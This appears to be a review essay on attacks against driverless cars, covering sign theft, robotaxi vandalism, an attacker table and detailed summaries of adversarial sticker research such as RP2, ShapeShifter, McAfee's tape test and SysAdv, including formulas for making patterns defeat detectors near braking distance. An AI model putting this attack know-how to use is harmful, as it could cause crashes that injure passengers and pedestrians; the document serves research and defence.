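Police soon charged three friends who admitted stealing many other signs in the area but denied touching this one. In 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

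The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Miller v. State* (2001) describes how weak the evidence was. The fallen stop sign had lost its top bolt, and a warning sign a tenth of a mile up the road had one bolt missing and the other partly unscrewed, which suggested that thieves had tampered with them. The friends had taken their other signs within five miles of the intersection. But they said they had done so on a Friday, days before the crash, and a prosecution witness had seen the signs at their home "a couple of days" earlier. According to trial testimony, the stop sign was still standing the day before the crash. Just one witness dated the thefts to that day, and he said only, "I believe they said the day before."

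The prosecutor twice told the jury that this witness was "relatively certain". The court called the case extremely close and reversed the manslaughter conviction because of the prosecutor's closing argument. It did the same for the other two defendants in *Cole v. State* (2001) and *Baillie v. State* (2001). One of the three judges thought the trial court should have acquitted them of manslaughter without sending the charge to the jury.

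The National Registry of Exonerations gives evidence for a different explanation. A defence expert who examined the post believed something had pushed the sign over. A driver testified that the day before the crash he had seen a lorry backing across the road towards the sign, and that the sign was on the ground when he returned after lunch. Several other people later said it had been down for days. The witness who had given the date of the thefts said he had lied under pressure from the prosecutor, who denied threatening him. The state attorney's office dismissed the manslaughter charges on 21 May 2001. Thirteen years later, *Go! Magazine* still described the case as a prank by three joyriders that had killed three people.

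Five years of police work and litigation did not settle whether a thief or a lorry had brought the sign down. The case supports Gilmer's point that a missing sign is dangerous whatever removed it, but it isn't an example of an attacker choosing the easy method, because nobody suggested that the three friends wanted to cause a crash.

*Go! Magazine* reports that seven states that keep records attribute an average of two deaths a year to vandalized or stolen signs, but it does not make clear whether that means two in each state or two altogether. *Is Stealing a Road Sign a Felony?* lists California, Oklahoma and South Carolina among the states that treat sign theft as a felony if somebody is hurt or killed as a result.

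### Attacks on driverless cars

The motives are often clearer when people attack the cars themselves, because many of them explain what they are doing or film it. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* uses police reports and *The New York Times* to cover the first year of these attacks in Arizona. People threw rocks, and one man slashed a van's tyres at an intersection. Another waved a handgun at the employee on board, and said he despised self-driving cars, citing the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in March 2018. One resident drove his Jeep head-on at a Waymo van until it stopped abruptly. He and his wife said one of the vans had nearly hit their ten-year-old son.

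San Francisco's cone protests were better organized. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel held a "Week of Cone" before state regulators were scheduled to vote, on the 13th, on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services in the city. The activists put ordinary traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. The cars stopped and, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, stayed where they were until a technician reset them. A Mission Local reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of one street within 45 minutes. In the activists' experience, a company crew could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

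In a report carried by KQED, one organizer said the group wanted a funny image of a traffic cone stopping a machine that had cost billions of dollars. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protest had little effect on its fleet.

Placing a cone on the car's bonnet stops it by triggering a safety feature. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. The detector correctly identifies the cone, but the planner misinterprets a cone on the car's own bonnet. This is therefore neither a hiding attack nor an appearing attack, and a car with a detector hardened against adversarial examples would still stop.

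Later attackers in San Francisco were more destructive. In February 2024, a crowd in Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations. That summer, Waymo sued one person for allegedly slashing the tyres of 19 cars in three days, and another for allegedly ramming a car twice with his Tesla. In September, masked groups spray-painted three cars in one evening, one with a passenger inside, while others recorded them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024).

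A few days later, men who wanted a woman's phone number blocked the Waymo she was riding in alone. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) notes that the car often stops in such situations, leaving the passenger stuck until the aggressors leave. Waymo called these events "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips.

Attacks on driverless cars continued in 2026. In July, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described a passenger left helpless during another act of vandalism, and *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reported an arrest in Los Angeles after a bystander filmed a man attacking a car. The fireworks incidents of 4 July may not have been attacks. At least two Waymos in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks, and one of them, which was empty, caught fire.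 *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026) blames the holiday's usual illegal fireworks, so the cars may have failed to recognize a hazard that nobody had aimed at them.

The longest series of attacks by one person began in Denver in September 2026, when Waymo opened its service there. About 30 times, a man stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo or put cones around it, then threw eggs at it. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* guesses that he was angry about lost business, because his car is registered to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, but nobody has confirmed this motive. Prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime, since the eggs did no lasting damage. Waymo disagreed, citing its cleaning costs. Cuthbertson puts these at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, while Attack of the Fanboy's *A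 man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* gives about $2,000 for all the incidents together. A passenger who filmed one attack said he had felt safe and the man had probably not noticed him. Officials were still looking into the attacks in early December, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

Everyone in these cases used cheap, familiar objects, and all they needed to know about the software was that the car stops for obstacles. To that extent, the cases support Gilmer's argument about cost. But his attacker wants cars to crash at an intersection, while these people mostly wanted to stop a car, damage it or be seen doing so. The cones and the blocking worked because the car perceived what was in front of it. Someone who hides a stop sign needs the car to miss it, and the record includes too few people with that goal to show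 which method they would choose. Crude attacks are also the ones that get noticed, so a list compiled from police reports and viral videos will contain few others.

### No known crash from an adversarial sticker

Researchers have fooled production cars in tests. The court records, agency figures and news reports consulted up to 4 December 2026 contain no crash or injury outside tests that was attributed to an adversarial sticker or pattern. These sources deal mostly with vandalism in general, so checking them falls well short of a systematic search of crash reports. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked people in the industry whether an attack with a misleading sign could happen today. They treated it as a concern for the future, if at all, and none cited a real case.

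The lack of reported cases is weak evidence, because such an attack could easily pass for something else. A stop sign with a few stickers on it still looks like a stop sign to a police officer, and *Go! Magazine* lists stickers among the most common kinds of vandalism. A road crew that cleans or replaces the sign removes the evidence. To prove the cause, an investigator would have to run the car's own software on images of the sign as it looked at the time. If the car had driver assistance, the police might never run that test, since the driver was supposed to be watching. A confession is also unlikely. Creston News (2020) reported that an Iowa county had put up trail cameras against sign vandals but had not caught anybody with them.

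A driverless taxi leaves better evidence, because its cameras record the approach to the sign and the operator can replay the recording through the detector. The public may still not hear the result. According to police reports cited by Jalopnik, Waymo sometimes refused to hand over photographs and video of attacks on its cars in Arizona. The company said it did report dangerous incidents and denied trying to avoid bad publicity.

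The lack of reported sticker attacks makes frequent attacks unlikely, but a handful could have gone unnoticed. Suppose that investigators would recognize and publicize one attack in ten. If there had been 20 attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. With 50 attacks, it would be about half a per cent.

### Who might attack, and how

Two kinds of attacker might use designed stickers, though the argument for both is largely theoretical. An extortionist could demand money from a taxi company by showing that a certain pattern reliably makes its cars run stop signs. The threat would extend to every car with the same software, whereas anybody could threaten to knock down signs, and the company could do little about it in any case. But slashing tyres would pressure the company with far less preparation, and none of the cases above involves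 a demand for money.

Someone who wants to harm a particular passenger might prefer a crash that looks like a software fault. A sticker is poorly suited to this because it affects every vulnerable car that passes, and the attacker would also have to know the passenger's route. If the aim is only to reach or frighten the passenger, standing in front of the car is enough, as it was for the men in San Francisco.

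| Attacker | Goal | Skill | Need for secrecy | Likely method | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement, or a video to share | None | Low, apart from hiding their face | Block the car or spray-paint it | Cases: San Francisco, 2024 |
| Protester or angry resident | Publicity, or fewer driverless cars nearby | None | Low for the act, often higher for the person's name | Cones, blocking, rocks, slashed tyres | Cases: Arizona, 2018; San Francisco, 2023 |
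| Sign thief | The sign itself | Enough to undo a bolt | High during the theft | Remove the sign, usually at night | Cases: student surveys in Iowa; thefts admitted in Florida |
| Extortionist | Money from a taxi company | Low for vandalism, high for a sticker that works reliably | High for the person's identity, but the company must see that the threat is real | Threats of vandalism, possibly a demonstrated sticker | Reasoning only |
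| Someone targeting one passenger | To reach, frighten or injure that person | None to stop the car, high to stage a software fault | Low for harassment, high for a staged crash | Stand or park in front of the car | Harassment: a case in San Francisco, 2024. Injury: reasoning only |

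## How adversarial stickers are made to work outdoors

An extortionist who threatened a taxi company with an adversarial sticker would have to show that it works on a real sign. This is difficult because printing, daylight and the camera's motion all alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

### Why printed patterns lose their effect

Distance is a major reason adversarial stickers lose their effect outdoors. Suppose a pattern makes each small dot on a sign 8 steps lighter or darker (out of 255), in no regular order. Close up, each camera pixel covers one dot. From four times as far away, each pixel covers a block of 16 dots and records their average, in which the lighter and darker dots largely cancel. That average typically differs from the original colour by only 2 steps, so the model receives about a quarter of the designed change.

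An oblique view compresses the sign in the image and shifts the dots relative to the camera's pixels. Sunlight and shade change all the colours, and the camera adds noise. Printers can't produce every colour a screen can show, and they get others slightly wrong. Many digital attacks also alter the background along with the object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that an attacker on the road can't control the background. Their paper is a later version of the sticker study that Gilmer and colleagues criticized.

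Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed real stop signs, altered each picture with three standard attacks, printed the results on office paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign. The attacks required full access to the target model, the detector YOLO, and the researchers deliberately allowed large changes to the pictures.

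At 0.5 metres, the most effective attack cut the share of prints that YOLO detected from 65 to 29 per cent. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, as YOLO detected 27 per cent of the same altered prints and 28 per cent of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a network reads most pictures of an altered sign correctly. YOLO missed most of these altered paper prints, but at 1.5 metres it missed the unaltered ones almost as often.

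One pattern, designed on a separate sign classifier, worked better from further away, probably because it was coarser than the patterns designed on YOLO. It reduced YOLO's detections from 67 to 47 per cent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 per cent at 1.5 metres.

Lu and colleagues fixed large posters of altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with the YOLO detector running in the car. The detector rarely misread the posters. In one run it labelled a poster a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. They argued that a majority vote over recent frames would therefore protect the car, and that adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact. But their attacks optimized each pattern for a single picture, and they left open whether someone could design a pattern that works at many distances and angles.

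### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by making the distortions part of the search. They called the method expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

maximise E[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) ], subject to E[ distance between t(x′) and t(x) ] < ε.

Here x is the original picture and t is a random transformation, such as rotation, resizing or added noise. P is the probability the model assigns to y\*, the wrong label the attacker wants, and E is the average over transformations. The limit ε applies to the transformed pictures that the model receives.

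At each step the program draws a few transformations at random, calculates how each pixel value affects the result under each of them, and makes the change that helps most on average. The logarithm heavily penalises failure in any view. For example, a pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 99 per cent in one view and 0.1 per cent in nine others scores −6.2 on average. A pattern that reaches 60 per cent in all ten views scores −0.5, and the program selects for higher scores.

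For a solid object, the transformation is a computer rendering from a random viewpoint. In a simple rendering, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the program can calculate how to change those colours.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs, applying 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the classifier gave 96.4 per cent of the transformed versions the label the attacker had chosen. For 200 patterns applied to computer models of objects such as a taxi and a teddy bear, the average was 83.4 per cent. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier consistently labelled a rifle. The attacker had to know the classifier's internals and decide in advance which distortions to prepare for.

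### The RP2 method

Eykholt and colleagues developed a similar method for road signs, which they called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the change d that solves

minimise λ‖M·d‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y\* ) ].

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the model's input. Multiplying the change d by M removes it wherever the mask is zero, which confines it to the sign or to a few patches on the sign. Eykholt and colleagues first let the search alter the whole sign to find where the model was most vulnerable. They then placed patches there and shaped them like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

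The first term is the size of the masked change multiplied by a weight λ, and it replaces a fixed limit on that size. A smaller λ produces a more visible pattern that usually works better.

To compute the non-printability score (NPS), the program multiplies together the distances from each colour in the pattern to every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the products. A colour that the printer can reproduce exactly adds nothing to the score because one of its distances is zero. Some later attacks use leaves or shadows instead of printing.

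The last term averages over views of the sign. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, either a photograph taken at a certain distance and angle or a version that the program has cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ fits the pattern to that picture, so a tilted sign gets a tilted pattern. J measures how far the model f's output is from y\*. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, but Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs because they thought simulations might miss some physical effects.

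Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 kinds of American sign and labelled 91 per cent of its test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, labelled 95.7 per cent correctly. Both take a 32-by-32-pixel picture of the sign as input, so each pixel covers about 2.4 centimetres of a 76-centimetre stop sign.

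In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to one side. For the road test, they mounted a phone on a car, filmed the approach from about 76 metres at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. A test counted as a success only if the classifier returned the label the attacker wanted.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Label wanted | Laboratory | Road test |
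|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full-size poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | No result given |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | No result given |

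Eykholt and colleagues do not give the number of frames in the road tests, so 87.5 per cent could mean 7 out of 8 or 70 out of 80. Some of the laboratory successes were narrow. In one picture, LISA-CNN gave a speed limit sign a score of 37 per cent and a stop sign 31 per cent.

The attacker needed access to the classifier's design and weights. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could get a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, but they did not test an attack without that access.

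The researchers also cropped every picture around the sign by hand before classifying it, which makes the attack easier. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in the picture, LISA-CNN returned the attacker's label 70 per cent of the time and GTSRB-CNN 60 per cent. Counting any wrong label, LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign 90 per cent of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100 per cent.

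### The dispute over detectors

In October 2017 Lu and colleagues responded to the first version of the RP2 study with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found the stop sign in every picture, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, because Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need statistics.

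"Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs" argues that cropping makes a classifier easier to fool than a detector. If someone cuts out the sign accurately and rescales it, the classifier always sees it at about the same size, so the pattern barely has to work at different distances. A detector has to find the sign by itself, and its boxes fit only roughly, so the pattern reaches the network at varying sizes and positions. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. An attacker also has to change fewer pixels in a 32-by-32-pixel image than in the larger area that the YOLO detector examines.

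This was a strong objection to the claim that the stickers endangered cars, but the experiment tested only whether stickers made for a classifier transferred to detectors. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that detectors might not be immune but that nobody had yet shown a physical adversarial example that fooled one.

Within months, three of the four sceptics had made a stop sign that Faster R-CNN could not detect, which they presented in a December 2017 paper, according to *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018). Chen and colleagues were not impressed, because the pattern was so strong and stood out so little from the background that people had trouble seeing the sign too.

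Chen and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Intel, designed their own signs to fool Faster R-CNN, with full access to the model. The model's first stage may propose many overlapping regions that contain parts of the same sign, and the attack has to change the label in all of them, so they averaged the loss over these regions as well as over simulated views. They changed only the red area so that people could still read the white letters.

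In the laboratory, a strong pattern designed to make the detector classify the sign as a person caused it to miss or mislabel the sign in 14 of 15 positions. A fainter version worked in only 2. Chen and colleagues used only the strong patterns for the road test and conceded that people would probably notice them.

The researchers put each altered sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away, at 5 to 15 miles an hour. The three videos had 1,217 frames in total. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame and recognized an altered one as a stop sign in only one frame. It classified the sign designed to be mistaken for a person as a person in 190 of 405 frames. That might not help an attacker much, because a car could well brake for a person standing at the roadside.

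The patterns transferred poorly to most other models. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the laboratory photographs. With the pattern designed to cause any error, six of the seven detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh did so in 12. The person pattern worked better against some of them. One detector found a stop sign in only 1 photograph, but another found it in all 15.

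The RP2 team had also moved on to detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed a hiding attack with full access to YOLO v2, which evaluates 1,805 possible boxes in every frame. The attack finds the box with the highest probability of containing a stop sign and changes the pattern to lower that probability. Once the highest probability is below the detector's threshold, YOLO v2 no longer reports the sign.

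Eykholt and colleagues made two other changes to RP2. They moved and rotated the sign at random within the simulated scenes, because their first patterns had failed whenever the sign was elsewhere in the picture. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the size of the change to the sign. This produced smoother patterns, which worked from further away.

They filmed two versions of the attack, a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector whose internals they had not used to design the attack. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

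| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The stickers, which are the more practical of the two, lost most of their effect when they had to work both outdoors and on an unfamiliar detector. Even the 18.9 per cent may overstate their effect, because a higher confidence threshold makes it easier for an attack to succeed. Faster R-CNN reported a sign only at a confidence of at least 80 per cent, whereas Chen and colleagues had counted any detection above 30 per cent.

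All the videos started about 9 metres from the sign. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking before it reached the stretch of road that Eykholt and colleagues tested. They also noted that a real system would generally rely on a majority of predictions, and left open whether the attack would work on a complete car. Other researchers have since retested such attacks on whole driving systems and commercial cars.

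The same paper describes a preliminary appearing attack, in which stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. The camera stayed within about 3 metres of the stickers.

Lu and colleagues were right that the first stickers did not threaten detectors, but they also doubted whether anyone could make one that did, and that doubt was soon out of date. By the summer of 2018, an attacker with a copy of the detector could hide a stop sign from it in most frames. Without a copy, success depended heavily on the model and the pattern. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a post by the RP2 team, suggested designing a pattern on several detectors at once to make it more likely to work on others.

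### McAfee's strip of tape

In the best-known test on a commercial car, the security company McAfee made a Tesla speed up by putting tape on a speed limit sign, and did not need a copy of the car's model to do it (Beene, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, 19 February 2020).

McAfee began by repeating the published sticker attacks on a classifier connected to a webcam. It then switched from stop signs to speed limits, because the cars of the time did not brake for stop signs on their own. Its researchers designed stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35-mile-an-hour sign, and tried them on two Tesla models from 2016. These cars read signs with a Mobileye camera system, whose software McAfee could not inspect. The stickers worked almost immediately, causing a car to display a limit of 85.

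The researchers then removed the stickers one by one to see how many the attack needed. One piece of black tape about 5 centimetres long, extending the middle stroke of the 3, was enough. People who saw the sign often did not realize that anyone had altered it. The tape still counts as an adversarial example, but the researchers found it by trial and error. Anyone with the right car and a roll of tape could have done the same, which fits Gilmer's view that attackers will prefer simple methods.

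The misread sign affected the car's speed only if the driver double-tapped a lever, which set the cruise control to the displayed limit. The car then began to accelerate towards 85 miles an hour, and the researchers braked well before it got there. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, reports that the test ended at 50 miles an hour and that the cruise control would still have slowed down for a car in front.

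According to Stumpf, the camera system's chip, the EyeQ3, came out in 2014, and Tesla installed it from September 2014 to October 2016. When McAfee published its results, Tesla had been using other hardware for more than three years. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which read the sign correctly. McAfee called this testing "very limited".

The weakness remained relevant despite its age, because cars stay on the road for many years. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 vulnerable Teslas had been sold, and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes might contain the chip. Nobody appeared to have tested the tape on the other makes. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the weakness in the autumn of 2019, and neither company announced plans to fix the existing cars. McAfee described the work as "highly academic" for the time being.

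### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 study of plain black and white stickers used LISA-CNN, the same model Eykholt and colleagues had used eight years earlier, so it is weak evidence about the detectors that carmakers use now.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested detectors for autonomous driving on a pedestrian rather than a sign. The pedestrian wore a pattern printed on a sheet of office paper while a car filmed the scene at about 7 kilometres an hour. The detector found the person with over 90 per cent confidence when the sheet was blank, but did not detect the person at all when it carried the pattern. The researchers had already tuned and tested their patterns digitally on the same detectors, which an attacker without access to a car's software could not do. They also measured how long the person stayed continuously undetected, which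 is more informative for a car than the share of frames with no detection because a tracker can bridge short gaps. By this measure, their pattern outperformed several earlier ones.

The ShapeShifter method still worked on a stop sign in 2026. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test car that approached a printed sign from 50 metres. The researchers had designed the pattern for the car's detector, so an attacker would again have needed access to that model. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres. These distances matter more for braking than the last 9 metres that Eykholt and colleagues filmed, but results at two distances do not show for how many frames in a row the detector would be fooled.

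The car also ran a second network, which assigns each pixel to an object instead of drawing boxes. This network still detected the sign at both distances, and the car's defence software found a mismatch between the two networks' outputs and logged an attack. An attacker who knew about this check could try to design a pattern that fools both networks, but would need access to both, and the pattern would have to work on each of them as distance, angle and daylight change.

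## From a missed detection to a missed stop

A car can still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses at 25 and 20 metres, as the test car's detector did in 2026. Whether it stops depends on its speed, how hard it can brake, and whether the detector picks up the sign at other distances. Most studies of adversarial stickers report only how often the stickers defeat the detector. This overstates the danger because the car needs only a short series of detections before it is too close to stop.

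### The deadline for detecting a sign

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from a speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, it stops in 15 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and in 26 metres if it brakes at 3.4. Wang and colleagues used these rates as the maximum and safe decelerations in their 2023 study of stop-sign attacks.

| Speed | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
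|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

The tracker determines how many detections the car needs before it reaches that distance. Baidu's driving software Apollo accepts an object after 4 detections in a row and drops it after 6 misses in a row. The open-source system Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5, and a setting from the research literature uses 4 and 40. At 30 miles an hour and 30 frames a second, a car travels 2.7 metres in 6 frames and 18 metres in 40.

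An attacker can therefore make the car run the stop sign in two ways. The sticker can keep the tracker from accepting the sign until it is too late to brake, or it can hide an accepted sign for so many frames in a row that the tracker drops it. Scattered misses have neither effect. If a sticker has a 98 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independent of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign for 40 frames in a row is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from research on trackers that a component-level success rate of up to 98 per cent may still not affect tracking.

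### Few tests of the whole system

In their 2022 review, Shen and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 16 of 63 attacks and defences on a whole driving system, real or simulated. For those involving camera object detection, the share was 7.4 per cent. By contrast, all the attack papers in a comparable review of drone security included system-level tests, as did 94 per cent of those in a review of speech recognition. Cost is part of the reason, since a self-driving test vehicle costs around $250,000 and needs a safe place to drive.

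Shen and colleagues built a shared test platform, PASS, that runs mainly in simulation, and tried three stop-sign attacks on it: ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing"), which Zhao and colleagues published in 2019. The simulated car approached an intersection under 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 miles an hour), lighting and weather. The attacks worked well at component level. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres, and at 10 miles an hour RP2 and SIB each hid it for 50 frames in a row. But RP2 and SIB caused no violations, and ShapeShifter caused them only at 10 miles an hour. The tracker had usually accepted the sign before the attack took effect, and kept it until the car stopped.

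A sticker may look different in a simulator than through a real camera. To check this, the researchers compared ShapeShifter's effect in 20 real drives with its effect in a similar simulated scene. The correlation between the two sets of detection results averaged 0.75. This is reasonable support for the simulator, but the comparison covers only one attack.

### No violations in 150 runs

Wang and colleagues relied less on rendered images by first testing the detectors outdoors. They printed full-size signs with published attack patterns and filmed them and the unaltered sign in the same way, from 45 to 4 metres away. The simulated car then received detections at the rates measured for each stretch of road. It used a planner from Apollo and a speed controller like the one in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

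The attacks were RP2, SIB and FTE. Jia and colleagues published FTE in 2022 as "Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles". None of the original teams could supply code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE and, for SIB, printed sign images that its designers had shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames under the original outdoor conditions, close to the published 63.5 per cent.

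| Attack | Detector | Component-level success | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

With ten runs at each speed, the car stopped before the line 150 times out of 150.

The highest figure in the table, 71.2 per cent, is a poor measure of the attack. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 cannot detect even an unaltered sign. The same calculation counts an unaltered sign as a successful attack in 66 per cent of frames. Between 20 and 10 metres, where detection matters most at these speeds, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

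SIB affected YOLO v3, but mostly too far from the sign to matter. At 30 miles an hour, the last useful detections come between 20 and 15 metres, where YOLO v3 still found the attacked sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. The car takes roughly 11 frames in this stretch, and the attack hides the sign in one of them on average. If misses are independent, a tracker that needs four detections in a row will accept the sign within these 11 frames about 98 per cent of the time. The chance of missing the sign in all of any given six frames, which would make Apollo's tracker drop it again, is 0.096 to the power of 6, or less than one in a million.

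This example depends on hard braking. A gentle stop from 30 miles an hour has to begin 26 metres away, and YOLO v3 rarely detected even an unaltered sign beyond 25 metres. Wang and colleagues also varied the settings for the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 miles an hour. The car never ran the sign with hard braking, but with gentle braking it did so in 20 per cent of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent using Autoware's. The average over six combinations of tracker and braking was 18 per cent. The result of zero violations therefore holds for a car that brakes hard and late, which passengers would probably find uncomfortable.

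The same study found that an attack on pedestrian detection was more dangerous than the stop-sign attacks. An older published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer, used without any redesign, caused collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds. The failure of the stop-sign attacks therefore does not mean that attacks on other objects will also fail.

### SysAdv, an attack designed around the braking distance

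Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier attackers had optimized for the wrong views of the sign. They redesigned the attacks to correct this and called the new design SysAdv.

Their first change concerns how large the sign appears in the frames. Let L be the sign's real width, f the camera's focal length and D the distance, so that the width in the image is s = fL/D. A car moving at speed v with a camera that takes η frames a second has recorded F = (D₀ − fL/s)η/v frames since it was at distance D₀. Differentiating by s gives the number of frames per unit of image width:

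dF/ds = ηfL/(vs²).

Halving the sign's width in the image quadruples the number of frames at that width, so the sign is small in most frames of the approach. Earlier attacks drew the sizes for their simulated views evenly from a range, which gave too much weight to close views. SysAdv draws each size s with probability proportional to 1/s².

The second change limits the optimization to distances that affect the outcome, from the point where the detector first finds an ordinary sign down to the braking distance. Closer than that, the car cannot stop in time whatever it detects, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the sign there. Dropping the close views also makes it easier to find a pattern that works in the remaining ones. In a separate simulation, an attack designed for a narrow range of sizes hid the sign in 70.5 per cent of frames on average, compared with 51.9 per cent for one designed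 for a wide range.

The next table gives the results before and after the redesign. The critical range is the stretch where detection can still affect the stop.

| Attack and detector | Success in all frames | Success in critical range | Violations, 25 mph | Violations, 30 mph | Violations, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% | Left out | Left out |
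| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | Left out |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 72 per cent, the increase of "around 70%" reported in the study. Changing only the sizes raised it to about 20 per cent, and changing only the range raised it to about 28 per cent. Success over all frames rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, so anyone who looked only at that measure would have seen a moderate improvement in an attack that had gone from harmless to dangerous.

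The entries marked "left out" need some caution. Wang and colleagues excluded speeds at which the car also ran an unaltered sign, but in their first experiment it had stopped for unaltered signs at all three speeds. They do not explain the difference. The remaining averages come from six combinations of attack and speed, with ten runs each.

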